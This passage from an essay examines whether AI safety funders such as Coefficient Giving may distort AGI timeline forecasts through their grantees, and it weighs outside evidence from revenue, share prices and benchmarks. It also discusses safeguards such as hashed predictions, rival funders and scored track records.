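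METR has a different mix of donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes a grant from a group of philanthropists that also supported the research organisation RAND. On its website, METR calls this its first funding on an institutional scale. According to its donation page, METR doesn't accept donations from employees of leading AI companies. This rule excludes a growing amount of potential funding, since Anthropic's staff are among the richest potential donors in the field. METR does accept free access to models, and free use of them, from the companies it evaluates.

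METR's best-known result is that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months for six years. METR says in *Why donate?* that its research is now central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative effects. That is fair, but it is also a reason for caution, because if the tasks METR chose are unusually easy for AI compared with ordinary work, this one measurement error could shorten dozens of forecasts at once, regardless of who paid for the measurement.

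Cotra is the clearest case of a funder's forecaster relying on a grantee. After shortening her timelines, she wrote that she now defers "a lot to Redwood and METR engineers", and that on a related question she was following the consensus in her local social circle. Those engineers build and test AI systems every day, so deferring to them is sensible. But Redwood is to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving. If Redwood's staff and Cotra both tell Coefficient Giving that AGI is near, it should not treat their views as two independent pieces of evidence.

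The AI Futures Project depends on funders other than Coefficient Giving. In a September 2025 update, the project reported the two sums in the table and said the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the next $500,000 of donations (AI Futures Project, 2025). The project's forecasts can still reach Coefficient Giving through the experts who read them.

### Evidence that safety funders don't pay for

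Oehlsen's timelines shortened partly because AI companies' revenue grew. This evidence doesn't come from grant-funded work, since customers pay for AI products they find useful, whatever AI safety researchers believe. However, high revenue doesn't show that AGI is near.

In the discussion of the 2023 contest, Sanders argued that the share prices of AI companies also implied AGI was far off. If AGI doubled a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, it would add $1,000 trillion over ten years. A company with a 10% chance of capturing 10% of that gain would be worth about $10 trillion, and no AI company was near that in 2023.

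Anthropic's listing in November 2026 priced 5% of its shares at $70 billion, which valued the company at about $1.4 trillion. That is 14% of Sanders's figure, but the gap has narrowed greatly. Investors now behave more like people who think AGI is possible soon, though they might pay as much for an ordinary, very profitable software company. Bond yields gave no such signal, since they fell after major model releases. Anyone using markets as an independent check on timelines would have to choose between stocks and bonds.

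Benchmark results are the most direct check on the forecasts, because other people can repeat the tests. AI's scores in 2022 surprised forecasters whom Open Philanthropy had paid. Those scores would have been hard to fake for a funder's benefit, and so would a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. When AI keeps scoring higher on outside tests than both sceptics and believers predicted, it makes sense for both to shorten their timelines.

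The outside evidence strongly supports the claim that AI has progressed faster than most people expected, but it is weaker support for any particular AGI date. Forecasting "AGI within five years" from a test score or a revenue figure requires a judgement about what is still missing, and the people who make that judgement for a living often work for organisations that AI safety donors fund. Feedback from funding could distort forecasts most at that step.

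### Whether the safeguards work

A funder can keep grantees from copying its opinion by withholding it, but only if it does so consistently. Open Philanthropy published a forecast of long timelines under a staff member's name, while some employees declined to discuss their views and some advisers reportedly kept shorter timelines secret. An applicant trying to guess what the funder believed would have found only the published forecast. Applicants who guess may also adapt to an opinion that nobody at the funder holds.

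A participant in the December 2025 thread proposed a partial solution for people who feel unable to publish their beliefs. The forecaster writes the belief down, uses a program to convert the text into a short code called a hash, and publishes only the code. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but if the forecaster releases the text later, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. If those advisers had published a hash in 2018, they could later have shown what they believed at the time. The hash wouldn't have helped anyone planning then, and a forecaster could cheat by publishing codes for several predicted dates and revealing only the most accurate one.

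Rival funders help if they form their opinions independently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators judge applicants separately, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share of its $34 million round at 86%, or about $29 million. Coefficient Giving committed about twelve times as much to AI safety that year. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research instead of applications. This gives applicants less chance to tailor a proposal, but makes it easier for staff to choose people who already agree with them. The Future Fund was a large rival for a few months, but its forecast drew on Open Philanthropy's reports.

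New donors from OpenAI and Anthropic could make the field less dependent on one organisation's opinion. But many of them work at companies where people commonly expect short timelines, so they may bring more money but little disagreement about timelines.

Published track records are the hardest safeguard to get around. Open Philanthropy scored forecasts it had paid for, Steinhardt registered his own predictions after seeing others fail, and Epoch AI checks forecasters' expectations for each year against what happened. A funder can use such scores to decide whom to believe, regardless of who shares its view. But nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival in advance, and Beckstead and colleagues noted in 2022 that superforecasters have proved their skill only on events much nearer in time.
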